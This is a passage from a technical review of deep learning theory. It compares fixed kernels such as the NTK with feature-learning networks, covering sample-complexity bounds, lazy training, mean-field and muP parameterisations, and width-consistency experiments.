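the same as before. Only the variance around this average changes, by a factor of $q$. If the network need not fit the labels exactly, the rescaling has the same effect on the average prediction as dividing the ridge by $q$. In this theory, finite width therefore does not give a fully connected network with one output a better measure of similarity. Baglioni and colleagues also studied such networks with the output divided by the width instead of its square root. Their theory attributes the improvement in test error there to lower variance, with little contribution from a better average prediction.

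The kernel of a convolutional network compares images patch by patch, and finite width can rescale different parts of the comparison by different amounts. For instance, if the centre of a picture usually shows whether the animal is a dog or a horse, matches between central patches could come to count for more than matches between corner patches. This changes the kernel's shape and so can change the average prediction. In fully connected networks with several outputs, finite width also does more than rescale the whole kernel by a single factor.

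The ensembles that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 show a similar division, with only the convolutional ones clearly beating the infinite NTK. The similarity is suggestive, but those networks had ten outputs and were trained by gradient descent, which differs from Bayesian sampling.

Baglioni and colleagues checked their theory by sampling trained weights from the Bayesian distribution. For fully connected networks of width 200 on handwritten digits, the predicted and measured test errors agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.999. Agreement was good for up to about ten hidden layers and about a thousand examples, but it deteriorated when both depth and dataset size were large. With more than five layers, they observed metastability, in which the network can stay for a long time in a state other than the most probable one.

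The rescaled kernel in this theory predicts the outputs of a whole population of Bayesian networks, while an after-kernel consists of the gradients of one network at the end of gradient descent. The theory is therefore consistent with Long's finding that the after-kernels of fully connected networks were much better than their initial kernels on handwritten digits. Long's finding also shows that a result about average Bayesian predictions doesn't imply that a fully connected network's gradients stay the same during training.

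## Tasks a fixed kernel learns slowly, and tasks it learns well

Changing the kernel during training helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For certain artificial tasks, researchers can prove how many examples a fixed kernel needs, and networks that learn features can learn from far fewer. On other tasks, no method can do much better than the fixed kernel, and on some, learning features makes the predictions worse.

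### A product of two unknown coordinates

Suppose each input is a list of 30 signs, $+1$ or $-1$, drawn uniformly at random, and the label is the product of two of them, $y = x_i x_j$. The learner doesn't know which two, so there are $30\times 29/2 = 435$ candidate targets. These candidates are orthonormal. Each has mean square 1, and any two are uncorrelated because multiplying them leaves a product of at least two independent random signs, which averages to zero.

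Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of the functions $k(\cdot,x_1),\dots,k(\cdot,x_n)$. Once the training inputs are drawn, these $n$ functions are fixed, and the labels affect only the weights. Every possible predictor lies in a space $V$ of dimension at most $n$. If the target is $g$, the squared error of any predictor in $V$ is at least $1-\|Pg\|^2$, where $Pg$ is the projection of $g$ onto $V$. Let $e_1,e_2,\dots$ be an orthonormal basis of $V$. Summing over all 435 candidates gives

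$$\sum_g \|Pg\|^2 = \sum_m \sum_g \mathbb{E}[g\,e_m]^2 \le \sum_m \mathbb{E}[e_m^2] = \dim V \le n.$$

The first inequality is Bessel's: the squared correlations of one function with a set of orthonormal functions can't add up to more than its own mean square. Dividing by 435 shows that the squared error, averaged over the candidates, is at least

$$1-\frac{n}{435}.$$

With 200 examples, the average error is at least 0.54, compared with an error of 1 for always predicting zero. Reducing the average to 0.1 takes at least 392 examples.

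This argument assumes only that the kernel doesn't depend on the labels. It covers the infinite NTK, the empirical NTK at initialisation and the NNGP kernel, with any ridge, and it would still hold if someone who knew the answer picked the weights. A kernel built for the pair $x_3x_7$ could learn that pair from a single example, but the average over all pairs would still obey the bound. The infinite NTK of a fully connected network has no favourite pair, since renumbering the coordinates leaves it unchanged. Its expected error is the same for all 435 targets, so the bound applies to each one. (It applies to the squared error. The share of wrong signs can be lower.)

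The labels contain enough information to learn much faster. A wrong pair matches each label with probability one half, so after 20 examples the expected number of wrong pairs that still fit is $434/2^{20}$, or about 0.0004. A program that tried every pair would almost certainly find the right one from those 20 examples.

A network with one hidden layer can represent the answer with two ReLU neurons, because $x_ix_j = |x_i+x_j|-1$ for signs, and $|z|$ is the sum of the ReLUs of $z$ and $-z$. The dimension count doesn't restrict a trained network, because the functions it adds up depend on the labels. If training concentrates the incoming weights on the two relevant coordinates, the output layer only has to fit a function of two inputs instead of 30. On a noisy version of this task, the networks of Vyas and colleagues did have lower error than both of their kernels.

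The lower bound on the kernel's average error rises as the product includes more coordinates. There are 4,060 products of three coordinates, so with 200 examples the average error is at least 0.95. In $d$ dimensions, the number of products of $k$ coordinates grows as $d^k$.

### Kernels that treat all directions alike

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out what such kernels can learn from a given number of examples in a more general setting, in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. The inputs are uniform on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the kernel is rotation-invariant, so rotating two inputs together doesn't change their similarity. The infinite NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth, as long as the initial weights are independent Gaussians. Shuffling the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image in the same way counts as a rotation, so it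 wouldn't change this kernel's predictions.

Suppose $n$ lies well between $d^{\ell}$ and $d^{\ell+1}$ for some whole number $\ell$. As $d$ grows, the error of kernel ridge regression approaches that of the best polynomial of degree $\ell$, and no other choice of weights does better. In 100 dimensions, the kernel learns roughly the linear part of the target up to 10,000 examples, adds the quadratic part between 10,000 and a million, and begins to learn the cubic part only beyond a million. For a purely cubic target such as $x_1^3-3x_1$, it is no better than always predicting zero until $n$ approaches $d^3$. Tuning the ridge doesn't help, because any sufficiently small ridge gives the same error.

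The reason is again the number of independent patterns. On the sphere in 30 dimensions, 464 of them are quadratic: 435 products of two different coordinates and 29 combinations of squares. A rotation-invariant kernel gives all 464 the same eigenvalue, so it learns them at the same pace even if the target contains only one.

The positive half of the theorem, that the kernel does learn the lower degrees, requires a kernel that gives some weight to each of them. The one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel $\Theta(\varphi)$ of the earlier worked example fails this condition. Replacing an input by its negative changes the angle $\varphi$ to $\pi-\varphi$, and

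$$\tfrac12\big[\Theta(\varphi)-\Theta(\pi-\varphi)\big] = \cos\varphi.$$

The odd part of a prediction, meaning the part that changes sign with the input, is therefore always linear, so this kernel can't learn a product of three coordinates from any number of examples. The finite network can't either, because the ReLU of $z$ equals $z/2+|z|/2$, which makes its odd part linear too. This limitation comes from the architecture, and giving the neurons biases or adding a second hidden layer removes it.

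Ghorbani and colleagues' starkest example of a gap is a target that is a single neuron, $\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$, with a nonlinearity that isn't a polynomial. A polynomial of any fixed degree leaves part of this target unfitted, so the kernel's error stays above a positive constant for any sample size that is a fixed power of $d$. An earlier proof that they cite shows that gradient descent on a one-neuron network needs only on the order of $d\log d$ examples, but that network has exactly the form of the target, so much of the answer is built in. Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general result showing that gradient descent learns targets that depend on several directions.

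### How one gradient step can find the relevant directions

A theorem of this kind followed three years later. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, studied polynomials of degree $p$ that depend on only $r$ directions in a $d$-dimensional input, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. The inputs are Gaussian and the labels can contain noise. A kernel needs on the order of $d^p$ examples, while their network with one hidden layer needs about

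$$d^2 r + d\,r^p.$$

With $d=100$, $r=2$ and $p=4$, and leaving out constants, that is 21,600 examples against 100 million.

The training procedure first subtracts the best constant and linear fit from the labels. It then takes one large gradient step on the hidden layer, with weight decay set to cancel the random initial weights exactly, so only the gradient remains. Finally, it draws new biases for the neurons and trains only the output weights, which amounts to ridge regression.

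The first step does the important work. For a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, the average gradient is

$$-\frac{2a}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,Hw + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $H$ is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. If the target ignores a direction, $H$ has no component there. For the product $x_1x_2$, $H$ swaps the first two entries of $w$ and sets the rest to zero, so after the step nearly all the weight lies on the two relevant coordinates. The output layer then works with random features in $r$ dimensions instead of $d$, which is why the second term of the sample count contains $r^p$ and not $d^p$.

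The $d^2$ comes from sampling noise. When $w$ has length 1, the useful part of the gradient has length about $1/\sqrt d$. Averaging over $n$ examples leaves a random error of about $1/\sqrt n$ in each of $d$ coordinates, for a total length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. This error is smaller than the useful part once $n$ exceeds $d^2$. For the product of two coordinates in 30 dimensions, $d^2$ is 900, which is no better than what a kernel achieves, so the theorem proves an advantage only from degree 3 upwards. For such products, Damian and colleagues point to earlier proofs that networks with one hidden layer can learn a noisy version from a number of examples proportional to $d$.

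The theorem also requires $H$ to reveal all $r$ directions. The cubic $x_1^3-3x_1$ fails this condition because its second derivative, $6x_1$, averages to zero. Without the condition, Damian and colleagues argue, there are targets of degree $p$ that no network trained by gradient descent can learn from fewer than about $d^{p/2}$ examples. This estimate is heuristic. The proof behind it covers methods that use the labels only through approximate averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[y\,h(x)]$, and it allows worst-case errors in those averages, whereas sampling errors are random. The estimate is also far below the kernel's $d^p$, so it doesn't rule out a network learning these targets from far fewer examples than the kernel needs.

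In a small experiment in ten dimensions, the target was the sum of a quadratic and a degree-4 pattern along one direction. The network reached almost zero excess error even with 100 neurons, while its linear approximation and a random-feature model learned only the quadratic part. In another experiment, Damian and colleagues kept the trained hidden layer and refitted the output weights to a different polynomial of the same direction. When the hidden layer had been trained on at least $d^2$ examples from the first task, a handful of examples from the second were enough to make progress. When it had been trained on only one or $d$ examples, the refit needed about $d^3$ from the second task, as a kernel with no prior information would.

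The size of the step also matters. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) let the number of examples, the input dimension and the width grow in proportion. Fixed rotation-invariant kernels can't beat the best linear model in this regime, in agreement with the $\ell=1$ case of Ghorbani and colleagues. Ba and colleagues took one gradient step on the hidden layer, then fitted the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data. The target depended on a single direction and had a linear part, which they did not subtract. A linear part is easier to detect than a second derivative because its contribution to the gradient doesn't shrink with $d$, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to pick out the direction.

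When the learning rate stayed constant as the width grew, the step always lowered the error but couldn't beat the best linear model, because the neurons moved so little that together they still behaved like linear features with added noise. When the learning rate grew as the square root of the width, each neuron's response changed by about as much as its initial size, and for certain targets the error fell below the lower bound for fixed kernels.

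### Adding to what the kernel already learns

In both proofs, the network moves far from its initial kernel, yet that kernel may already fit part of the target well. Nichani, Bai and Lee (2022), in *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime*, looked for a way to keep that fit. Their target is any polynomial of degree $k$ plus a few terms of the form $(\beta\cdot x)^{k+1}$, each depending on one direction. The NTK needs about $d^{k+1}$ examples to learn the whole target, because the extra terms have degree $k+1$. Nichani and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn it from about $d^k$. The linear term in the network's expansion around its initial weights fits the general polynomial, and the quadratic term fits the rest.

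To keep the two from interfering, Nichani and colleagues added four penalties to the loss, some of which require knowledge of how the inputs are distributed. The penalties stop the weights from moving in directions that would only help the linear term memorise the training labels. In a test with 100 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the model without the penalty against memorisation fitted its training data but had a test error of about 0.6. A strong enough penalty reduced this to about 0.2. They also trained ordinary networks by plain gradient descent on a general quadratic plus a cubic term that depends on only a few directions. The number of examples needed for a low test error grew roughly as $d^2$, so the penalties may not be necessary in practice.

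Leaving out constants and logarithms other than the one in the second row, the sample counts compare as follows:

| Target in $d$ dimensions | Fixed kernel | Network | With $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two unknown coordinates | $d^2$ | $d$ | 10,000 against 100 |
| A single neuron | More than any fixed power of $d$ | $d\log d$ | No finite estimate against 460 |
| Degree 4 in two directions | $d^4$ | $2d^2+16d$ | 100 million against 21,600 |
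| Any quadratic plus a cubic in few directions | $d^3$ | $d^2$ | 1 million against 10,000 |
| Any polynomial of degree 4 | $d^4$ | $d^4$ | 100 million for both |

### Dense and smooth targets

The target in the last row of the table, a general polynomial of degree $p$, has no special structure for feature learning to use. It has on the order of $d^p$ free coefficients, and no method can determine them from many fewer examples. Nichani and colleagues note that the NTK is minimax optimal for such targets, meaning that no method has a better worst-case guarantee.

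The experiments of Mori and Ueda seem to show the same contrast. The NTK failed when the label was a single product of two coordinates. When the label was "global", the sign of a sum of such products over all positions, every coordinate mattered, and the kernel's accuracy was comparable to that of finite networks or somewhat lower. However, the inputs had 500 dimensions in the first task and only 100 in the second, so a rotation-invariant kernel had to distinguish 124,750 products in the first and 4,950 in the second. This difference alone could explain much of the kernel's better accuracy on the second task, though it doesn't affect the comparison between kernel and network within each task.

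A kernel can also do better than a network that learns features. In the best-known case, image classification, fully connected networks tend to be more accurate when training keeps them in the kernel regime, while convolutional networks do better outside it. Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, attribute this to the sparsity of the learned features. Suppose two neurons with almost the same incoming direction must together contribute 1 to the output. Kernel regression minimises the sum of squared coefficients, which is 1 if one neuron supplies the whole contribution and 0.5 if each supplies half, so it spreads the contribution over as many neurons as possible. Feature learning from small initial weights acts more like minimising the sum of absolute values, which is 1 either way, so a neuron with even a slightly better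 direction can end up supplying all of it.

A network that uses few directions is well suited to learning a product of two coordinates. But a ReLU network with few active neurons computes a function with a few sharp creases, which poorly matches a target that varies gently in every direction. The kernel averages over infinitely many neurons, so it gives a smoother function. Petrini and colleagues calculated how fast the error falls for random smooth targets on a sphere and found that the methods without feature learning generalised better, even in high dimensions.

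For images, smoothness under small deformations matters most. A slightly stretched picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so a good predictor's output should hardly change. Petrini and colleagues found that feature learning can make the predictions of fully connected networks less smooth, and smoothness under deformations is known to correlate with lower test error. These findings make it plausible that sparsity causes the errors, as they propose, but don't prove it.

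The ensemble results of Lee and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation for a kernel's advantage, which is that its predictions don't vary with random initialisation. But the networks in those ensembles were trained with small learning rates and probably stayed close to the kernel regime, so the results don't show how averaging would affect networks with strong feature learning. Both explanations could be right, but for different ways of training.

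### When the inputs or the architecture point the right way

The theorems for rotation-invariant kernels assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Real data rarely do, and Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, showed how much this can help a kernel. In their model, the target depends on $d_0$ of the $d$ directions. The inputs have variance $s$ in each of those directions and variance 1 in the others. To learn a polynomial of degree $\ell$, the kernel needs about $d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell}$ examples, where the effective dimension is

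$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max\!\big(d_0,\; d/s\big).$$

With $d=1{,}024$ and $d_0=16$, the values in the simulations, and a quadratic target, the kernel needs about a million examples if $s=1$. At $s=16$ the effective dimension is 64 and the kernel needs 4,096 examples. At $s=64$ it needs 256, the same number as if it were run on only the 16 relevant directions. The kernel never learns which directions matter. It benefits from a larger $s$ because directions with a large variance dominate the similarity between inputs, and here these happen to be the relevant ones.

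In the simulations, a network of 4,096 neurons had a much lower test error than the infinite NTK. As $s$ decreased, the kernel's error rose quickly and the network's rose more slowly. Ghorbani and colleagues' theory doesn't explain the rise in the network's error, since the best error a network of a given size could achieve doesn't depend on $s$.

Architecture can supply similar help. If the architecture in the sign task assumes that the two coordinates are neighbours in the list, only 29 candidate pairs remain, and a kernel built from products of neighbours can learn the target from a few dozen examples. Favero analyses convolutional networks at infinite width, where they become kernel methods, and finds that they avoid the curse of dimensionality (the very rapid growth in the number of examples needed as inputs get larger) when the target is local, meaning that it depends on small patches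 of the image. (Mori and Ueda use "local" for labels that depend on few coordinates, wherever these are.) The convolutional kernels adapt to the spatial scale of the target even though no features change during training.

Many natural tasks are hierarchical as well as local, with objects made of parts and parts made of smaller parts. Favero models such data with simple grammars and studies how diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, learn them. Favero shows that the number of examples these models need to learn a grammar grows only polynomially with the input dimension. This suggests that hierarchical structure makes high-dimensional learning feasible. But the result is about generating data, not classifying it, so we can't use it to estimate how many more examples a fixed kernel would need.

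### Too few examples to find the features

The sample counts for networks also explain why kernels can do better on small datasets. In the theorem of Damian and colleagues, the hidden layer finds the relevant directions only after about $d^2$ examples. With fewer, sampling noise dominates the gradient, and a large step replaces random features with features fitted to noise. The kernel also learns little from so few examples, but its features are fixed, so it avoids this error. It may do quite well if the inputs vary most along the relevant directions.

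Random initialisation is another source of error for the network. Mori and Ueda trained networks with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons on the sign of a product of three coordinates. The networks failed on small training sets, and their errors varied a lot between runs. Wider layers reduced both the errors and the variation, so extra width helped on a task that the infinite NTK could hardly learn.

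### From the proofs to real images

The theorem for inputs on a sphere makes a wrong prediction about photographs if the dimension is taken to be the number of pixels. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, which are small greyscale pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. Learning a quadratic function of the pixels would take roughly $784^2$, or about 615,000, images, so the theorem implies that a rotation-invariant kernel can learn only a linear function. Yet Ghorbani and colleagues found that the kernels, a network with one hidden layer and a simple quadratic model all had similar accuracy, and only the linear fit was clearly worse. A quadratic fit would be consistent with the theory only if the effective dimension of these images were below about 245, the square root of 60,000.

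This explanation is plausible because most of the variation between images lies in low spatial frequencies (broad areas of light and dark), and the labels also depend mostly on these. Ghorbani and colleagues tested it by adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which makes the inputs vary more equally in all directions. The kernels' accuracy fell rapidly, while the network's fell much less.

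Ghorbani and colleagues also did the reverse, replacing the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance. This removes the part of the label that depends on broad patterns, so the methods have to rely on fine detail. The kernels again got worse much faster than the networks, both for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The experiments support the idea that kernels do well on images when the directions of high variance are also the informative ones. They don't show that unaltered images have the exact structure of the model, and the researchers expect the low-dimensional structure of real images to be nonlinear.

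The theory for networks is further from practice than the theory for kernels. The guarantees of Damian, Ba and Nichani and their colleagues all assume a single hidden layer, whereas the networks that clearly beat their kernels on CIFAR-10 have several convolutional layers. The guarantees also depend on modified training. Damian and colleagues train the layers one after the other, Ba and colleagues use fresh data for the output layer, and the result of Nichani and colleagues requires their penalties. These results establish that some gradient-based procedure can do what no fixed kernel can. For ordinary training, the evidence on such tasks is still experimental. It comes from the plain gradient descent runs of Nichani and colleagues and from Mori and Ueda, who trained all layers together with a tuned learning rate.

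The proofs also predict that a kernel on a sphere improves in stages, with a long plateau before it learns each new polynomial degree, whereas measured errors on images tend to follow smooth power laws. One likely reason is that the variance of real images is spread over many scales, so the stages overlap. The 2025 scaling model of Bordelon and colleagues assumes a power law from the start, and in it the benefit of feature learning also depends on the task. Feature learning nearly doubles the exponent on a task as hard as CIFAR-5m, but helps less on tasks that the initial kernel learns faster. It multiplies a kernel exponent of 0.5 by 1.33, and gives no gain when the exponent is 1 or more.

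None of the proofs requires a narrow network. The error bound in Damian and colleagues' theorem contains a term that shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so a wider network has a better guarantee under their procedure. Ba and colleagues needed a learning rate that grows with width to do better than the limit for fixed kernels. The gaps in the table are therefore between fixed and learned features, and a very wide network can have either, depending on how its training scales with width.

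## Infinitely wide networks that still learn features

Whether a very wide network learns features or keeps the ones it started with depends on the scale of its output. A model doesn't need to be wide to train in the kernel regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that multiplying a model's output by a large enough constant makes almost any smooth model train like its linear approximation, provided the output starts near zero.

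### Lazy training with a single parameter

The one-parameter model $f(\theta)=\alpha(\theta^2-1)$ outputs zero at $\theta=1$. Training it from there to output 1 moves $\theta$ to $\sqrt{1+1/\alpha}$. Its gradient is $2\alpha\theta$, so its kernel is $4\alpha^2\theta^2$, which grows during training by a factor of $1+1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the kernel doubles, and at $\alpha=100$ it grows by 1%. When $\alpha$ is large, a tiny change in $\theta$ produces the required output, so the gradient hardly changes.

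For a general model with squared loss, Chizat and colleagues measure this with

$$\kappa = \|f(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|\nabla f(\theta_0)\|^2},$$

which combines the initial error, the curvature of the model and the size of its gradient. Training is lazy when $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies the curvature by $\alpha$ and the squared gradient by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$. In the one-parameter model it equals $1/(2\alpha)$.

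Chizat and colleagues proved that over any fixed training time, the weights then move by order $1/\alpha$ and the outputs stay within order $1/\alpha$ of the linear model's. For squared loss, the result extends to unlimited training time if the model has enough parameters to fit every label. Large initial weights can have the same effect as a large multiplier. For example, doubling every initial weight in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases multiplies the output by four.

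In one experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained such a network on inputs with 100 dimensions, using labels from a network with only three neurons. As they increased the initial weights, the trained network still fit the training data almost perfectly, but its test error rose until it matched that of the linear approximation. Convolutional networks for images also did worse as training became lazier. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain why neural networks succeed on difficult tasks.

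For a network with one hidden layer of width $w$ and an output factor $s(w)$, the average $\kappa$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt w}+\frac{1}{w\,s(w)}.$$

With the NTK's factor of $1/\sqrt w$, both terms of the bound on $\kappa$ vanish as the width grows, so the network must become lazy. With a factor of $1/w$, the second term stays at 1. A small $\kappa$ guarantees lazy training, but training can also be lazy when $\kappa$ is larger, so this bound alone doesn't show that the network with the $1/w$ factor learns features.

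### The same calculation with a smaller output factor

To see that it does, take the network from the derivation of the NTK limit and divide its output by $w$ instead of $\sqrt w$:

$$f(x)=\frac1w\sum_{j=1}^w a_j\,\sigma(v_j\cdot x).$$

The gradients are now smaller by a further factor of $\sqrt w$, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to $w$ for the output to learn at the same speed. With a learning rate of $w$, gradient flow gives

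$$\frac{dv_j}{dt}=-a_j\sum_{i=1}^n (u_i-y_i)\,\sigma'(v_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i.$$

The equation no longer contains the width, so each pre-activation moves by order 1 however many neurons there are. At width 10,000, a pre-activation that starts with a typical size of 1 moves by about 1, compared with about 0.01 under the NTK parameterisation.

The two networks nevertheless start with the same kernel. The inner product of the gradients contains a factor of $1/w^2$, and multiplying by the learning rate leaves $1/w$ times the sum over neurons, as before. If both outputs start at zero, the two networks therefore begin learning in the same way. Their learning later differs because the neurons in the average now change.

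One case has an exact solution. Suppose the neurons are linear, the only training input is the number 1, and its label is $y$. The output is then the average of $a_jv_j$, and the kernel $K$ is the average of $a_j^2+v_j^2$, which starts at 2 in a very wide network. Gradient flow multiplies every sum $a_j+v_j$ by a common factor $e^{s}$ and every difference $a_j-v_j$ by $e^{-s}$. This makes the output $\sinh 2s$ and the kernel $2\cosh 2s$, so

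$$K=2\sqrt{1+f^2}.$$

If the label is 1, the kernel ends at 2.83, 41% above its starting value, even at infinite width. Under the NTK parameterisation, the average of $a_jv_j$ only has to reach $1/\sqrt w$, and the kernel ends at $2\sqrt{1+1/w}$, which is 2.0001 at width 10,000. A typical weight moves by 0.47 in the first network and by 0.005 in the NTK network.

For networks with one hidden layer, theorists call the limit with output factor $1/w$ the mean-field limit. Each neuron affects the others only through the average output, so one can describe training as the movement of a distribution of neurons.

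### Changing width and output scale separately

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, tested whether the same division appears in deeper networks. They used the NTK parameterisation, subtracted the network's initial function from its output and multiplied the result by $\alpha$, which they varied over 11 orders of magnitude. For a network of width $w$, $\alpha=1$ gives the usual NTK output factor of $1/\sqrt w$, and $\alpha=1/\sqrt w$ gives a factor of $1/w$. In their main experiment, they trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, merging the ten classes into two.

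At every width, the test error switched from one level to another as $\alpha$ grew, always at about the same value of $\alpha\sqrt w$. The relative change in the kernel also depended on width and $\alpha$ only through this product. A network with 10,000 neurons per layer and $\alpha=0.01$ therefore learns features about as strongly as one with 100 neurons per layer and $\alpha=0.1$.

Which regime had the lower test error depended on the architecture and the images. All of these comparisons used two classes, and those on photographs, digits and clothing used 10,000 training images:

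| Network | Images | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear; best at intermediate $\alpha$ |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 or 9 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | Handwritten digits | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | Handwritten letters | Lazy |
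| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | Digits reduced to ten numbers | Feature learning, slightly |

On Fashion-MNIST, lazy training remained better after averaging the predictions of 20 networks, so its advantage there can't come only from lower variance over initialisations. This supports the explanation by Petrini and colleagues that feature learning gives fully connected networks less smooth predictions. One weakness of the comparison is that the classes were divided into two groups at random. A network has less to gain from recognising shoes as a category if some kinds of shoe are in one group and some are in the other.

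More data may also change the size of the gap. Geiger and colleagues report from follow-up work that, for convolutional networks on handwritten digits, the data-scaling exponent is 1/2 with feature learning and 1/3 without it. Halving the error would therefore take four times as much data with feature learning and eight times as much without it.

With $\alpha\sqrt w$ held constant, test error fell as the networks widened in both regimes. The ensemble's error hardly depended on width, so the improvement came from lower variance. This explains a puzzling result from the group's 2019 experiments, in which an ensemble of 64-channel networks beat much wider single networks on CIFAR-10. Those experiments kept $\alpha$ fixed, so widening the networks increased $\alpha\sqrt w$ and moved them towards lazy training, where convolutional networks perform less well.

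### Every way of scaling the layers

A deep network offers more choices because each layer can have its own scaling. Yang and Hu (2020) classified these choices in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. In their scheme, the weights in layer $l$ are $w^{-a_l}$ times a set of trainable parameters whose initial variance is $w^{-2b_l}$, and the learning rate is proportional to $w^{-c}$. A choice of these exponents is called a parameterisation.

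Some choices of exponents make the signals or outputs grow without bound as the network widens, and others keep its function from changing during training. For the remaining choices, Yang and Hu proved that the exponents determine a single number $r\ge0$ that sets the type of limit. The activations in the last hidden layer change by order $w^{-r}$ during training. If $r=0$, the network learns features at infinite width. If $r$ is positive, training becomes gradient descent with a fixed kernel, as in the NTK parameterisation, where $r=1/2$.

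The theorem covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smooth approximation of the ReLU, trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. It needs the nonlinearity and isn't true by definition, because a linear network that trains only its hidden layer can learn features and still follow a fixed kernel.

The classification also excludes any limit in which the kernel evolves by a simple higher-order extension of the NTK equations. The second-order model that the 2022 study of dogs and horses tested can therefore describe a finite network at best, not the infinite-width limit of any parameterisation in this family.

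The standard parameterisation also leads to a kernel. Yang and Hu showed that with a learning rate of order $w^{-c}$, one training step changes the output by order $w^{1-c}$, so the rate must shrink as $1/w$ to keep the output finite. At that rate, each hidden activation changes by only about $1/\sqrt w$. Ordinary networks can still learn features because people can choose a learning rate that works for their finite width. In tests on CIFAR-10 with two hidden layers, the largest usable rate did fall as $1/w$.

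The maximal update parameterisation (muP) makes two changes to the standard one:

- It divides the output by $\sqrt w$ and keeps the learning rate constant. The output weights already have a size of about $1/\sqrt w$, so the total factor is $1/w$.
- It makes the updates to the first layer $w$ times larger. Without this change the first layer's pre-activations would move by only about $1/w$, and only the later layers would learn features.

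Under muP, every layer's update changes the activations by order 1, the largest change possible without the signals growing with width. Yang and Hu proved that muP is the only stable parameterisation in the family they studied that does this in every layer and also gives the initial output weights their largest possible effect on learning. For a single hidden layer, muP is equivalent to the mean-field limit.

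*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers. For these, the alternative to feature learning is a nonlinear version of the kernel regime, in which changes to the function are no longer proportional to its errors. This is consistent with Sernau's finding that an infinite-width limit based on rules like Adam's can do better than the NTK without learning features.

### Comparisons at infinite width

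Yang and Hu computed the muP limit exactly for two tasks. The first was Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from a body of text and is tested on analogies, such as which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". The second was Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, where a network must learn new characters from a few labelled examples. On both tasks, the muP limit did better than both the NTK and finite networks. The finite networks that learned features came closer to the limit as they got wider.

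These results clearly show an infinite-width network beating finite ones, but the tasks strongly favour feature learning. In the NTK limit, the word vectors stay essentially random, so they are almost no help with analogies. Yang and Hu proved more generally that pretraining in the kernel regime is no better than random initialisation when one later replaces the output layer. Classifying CIFAR-10 from scratch does not require feature learning, and a fixed kernel can do reasonably well at it.

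The networks were also very simple. Yang and Hu used the fact that an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer, $d$ inputs and $d_o$ outputs behaves exactly like a network of width $d+d_o$ with special initial weights. The exact solution above is an example, since a single number $s$ described all the neurons. Deep nonlinear networks have no such shortcut. Their hidden weight matrices carry signals forward and gradients backward, so the activations at any step depend on the gradients at every earlier step. Computing the limit requires tracking how all these quantities vary together, and their number grows as training continues.

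The amount of computation required helps explain why the literature has many more CIFAR-10 results for the NTK than for feature-learning limits. The adaptive kernels of Lauditi and colleagues are an exception.

### Practical networks and their feature-learning limit

When the limit itself takes too much computation, researchers can check whether networks stop changing as they get wider. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) did this for muP networks in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. (Vyas also led the 2022 study, with different coauthors.) They trained most of their networks on each example only once, so the training loss measured performance on new data. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they made several passes through the data but altered the images heavily each time. For Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they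 trained networks to fill in hidden words.

| Data | Network | Training | Width at which loss curves nearly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m | 18-layer residual network | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | 18-layer residual network | Four passes | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 | 4-layer transformer | One pass | About 4,000 |

All of these widths are within the range that people use; GPT-3 has a width of up to 12,288. Wide networks agreed not only in average loss but also, nearly, in their outputs on individual test examples. In the CIFAR-5m runs, even the jumps in the loss from large learning rates and small batches matched. In the residual networks, the pre-activations were normally distributed at first. After training, they had a different distribution that was much the same at every large width, so these networks had changed their features consistently.

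On the harder tasks, narrow networks followed the common curve for a while and then fell behind, while wider ones stayed on it longer. The same happened with a GPT-2-style language model trained on 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text. The width needed to approximate the limit therefore increases with training time.

Vyas and colleagues fitted the training losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 with

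$$L(w)=C\,w^{-\beta}+D,$$

and the fit was excellent in both cases. A positive $\beta$ means that the loss settles at a finite value $D$ as the width grows. But the exponents differed between the tasks and were far from 1, the value that Bahri and colleagues derived for very wide networks. Late in training, these networks had apparently moved too far from their limit for the first term of a $1/w$ series to describe the difference.

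In one experiment closer to the overparameterised setting, they trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes, until the networks were about 95% accurate. The test-error curves again converged at practical widths.

### The bias of narrow width

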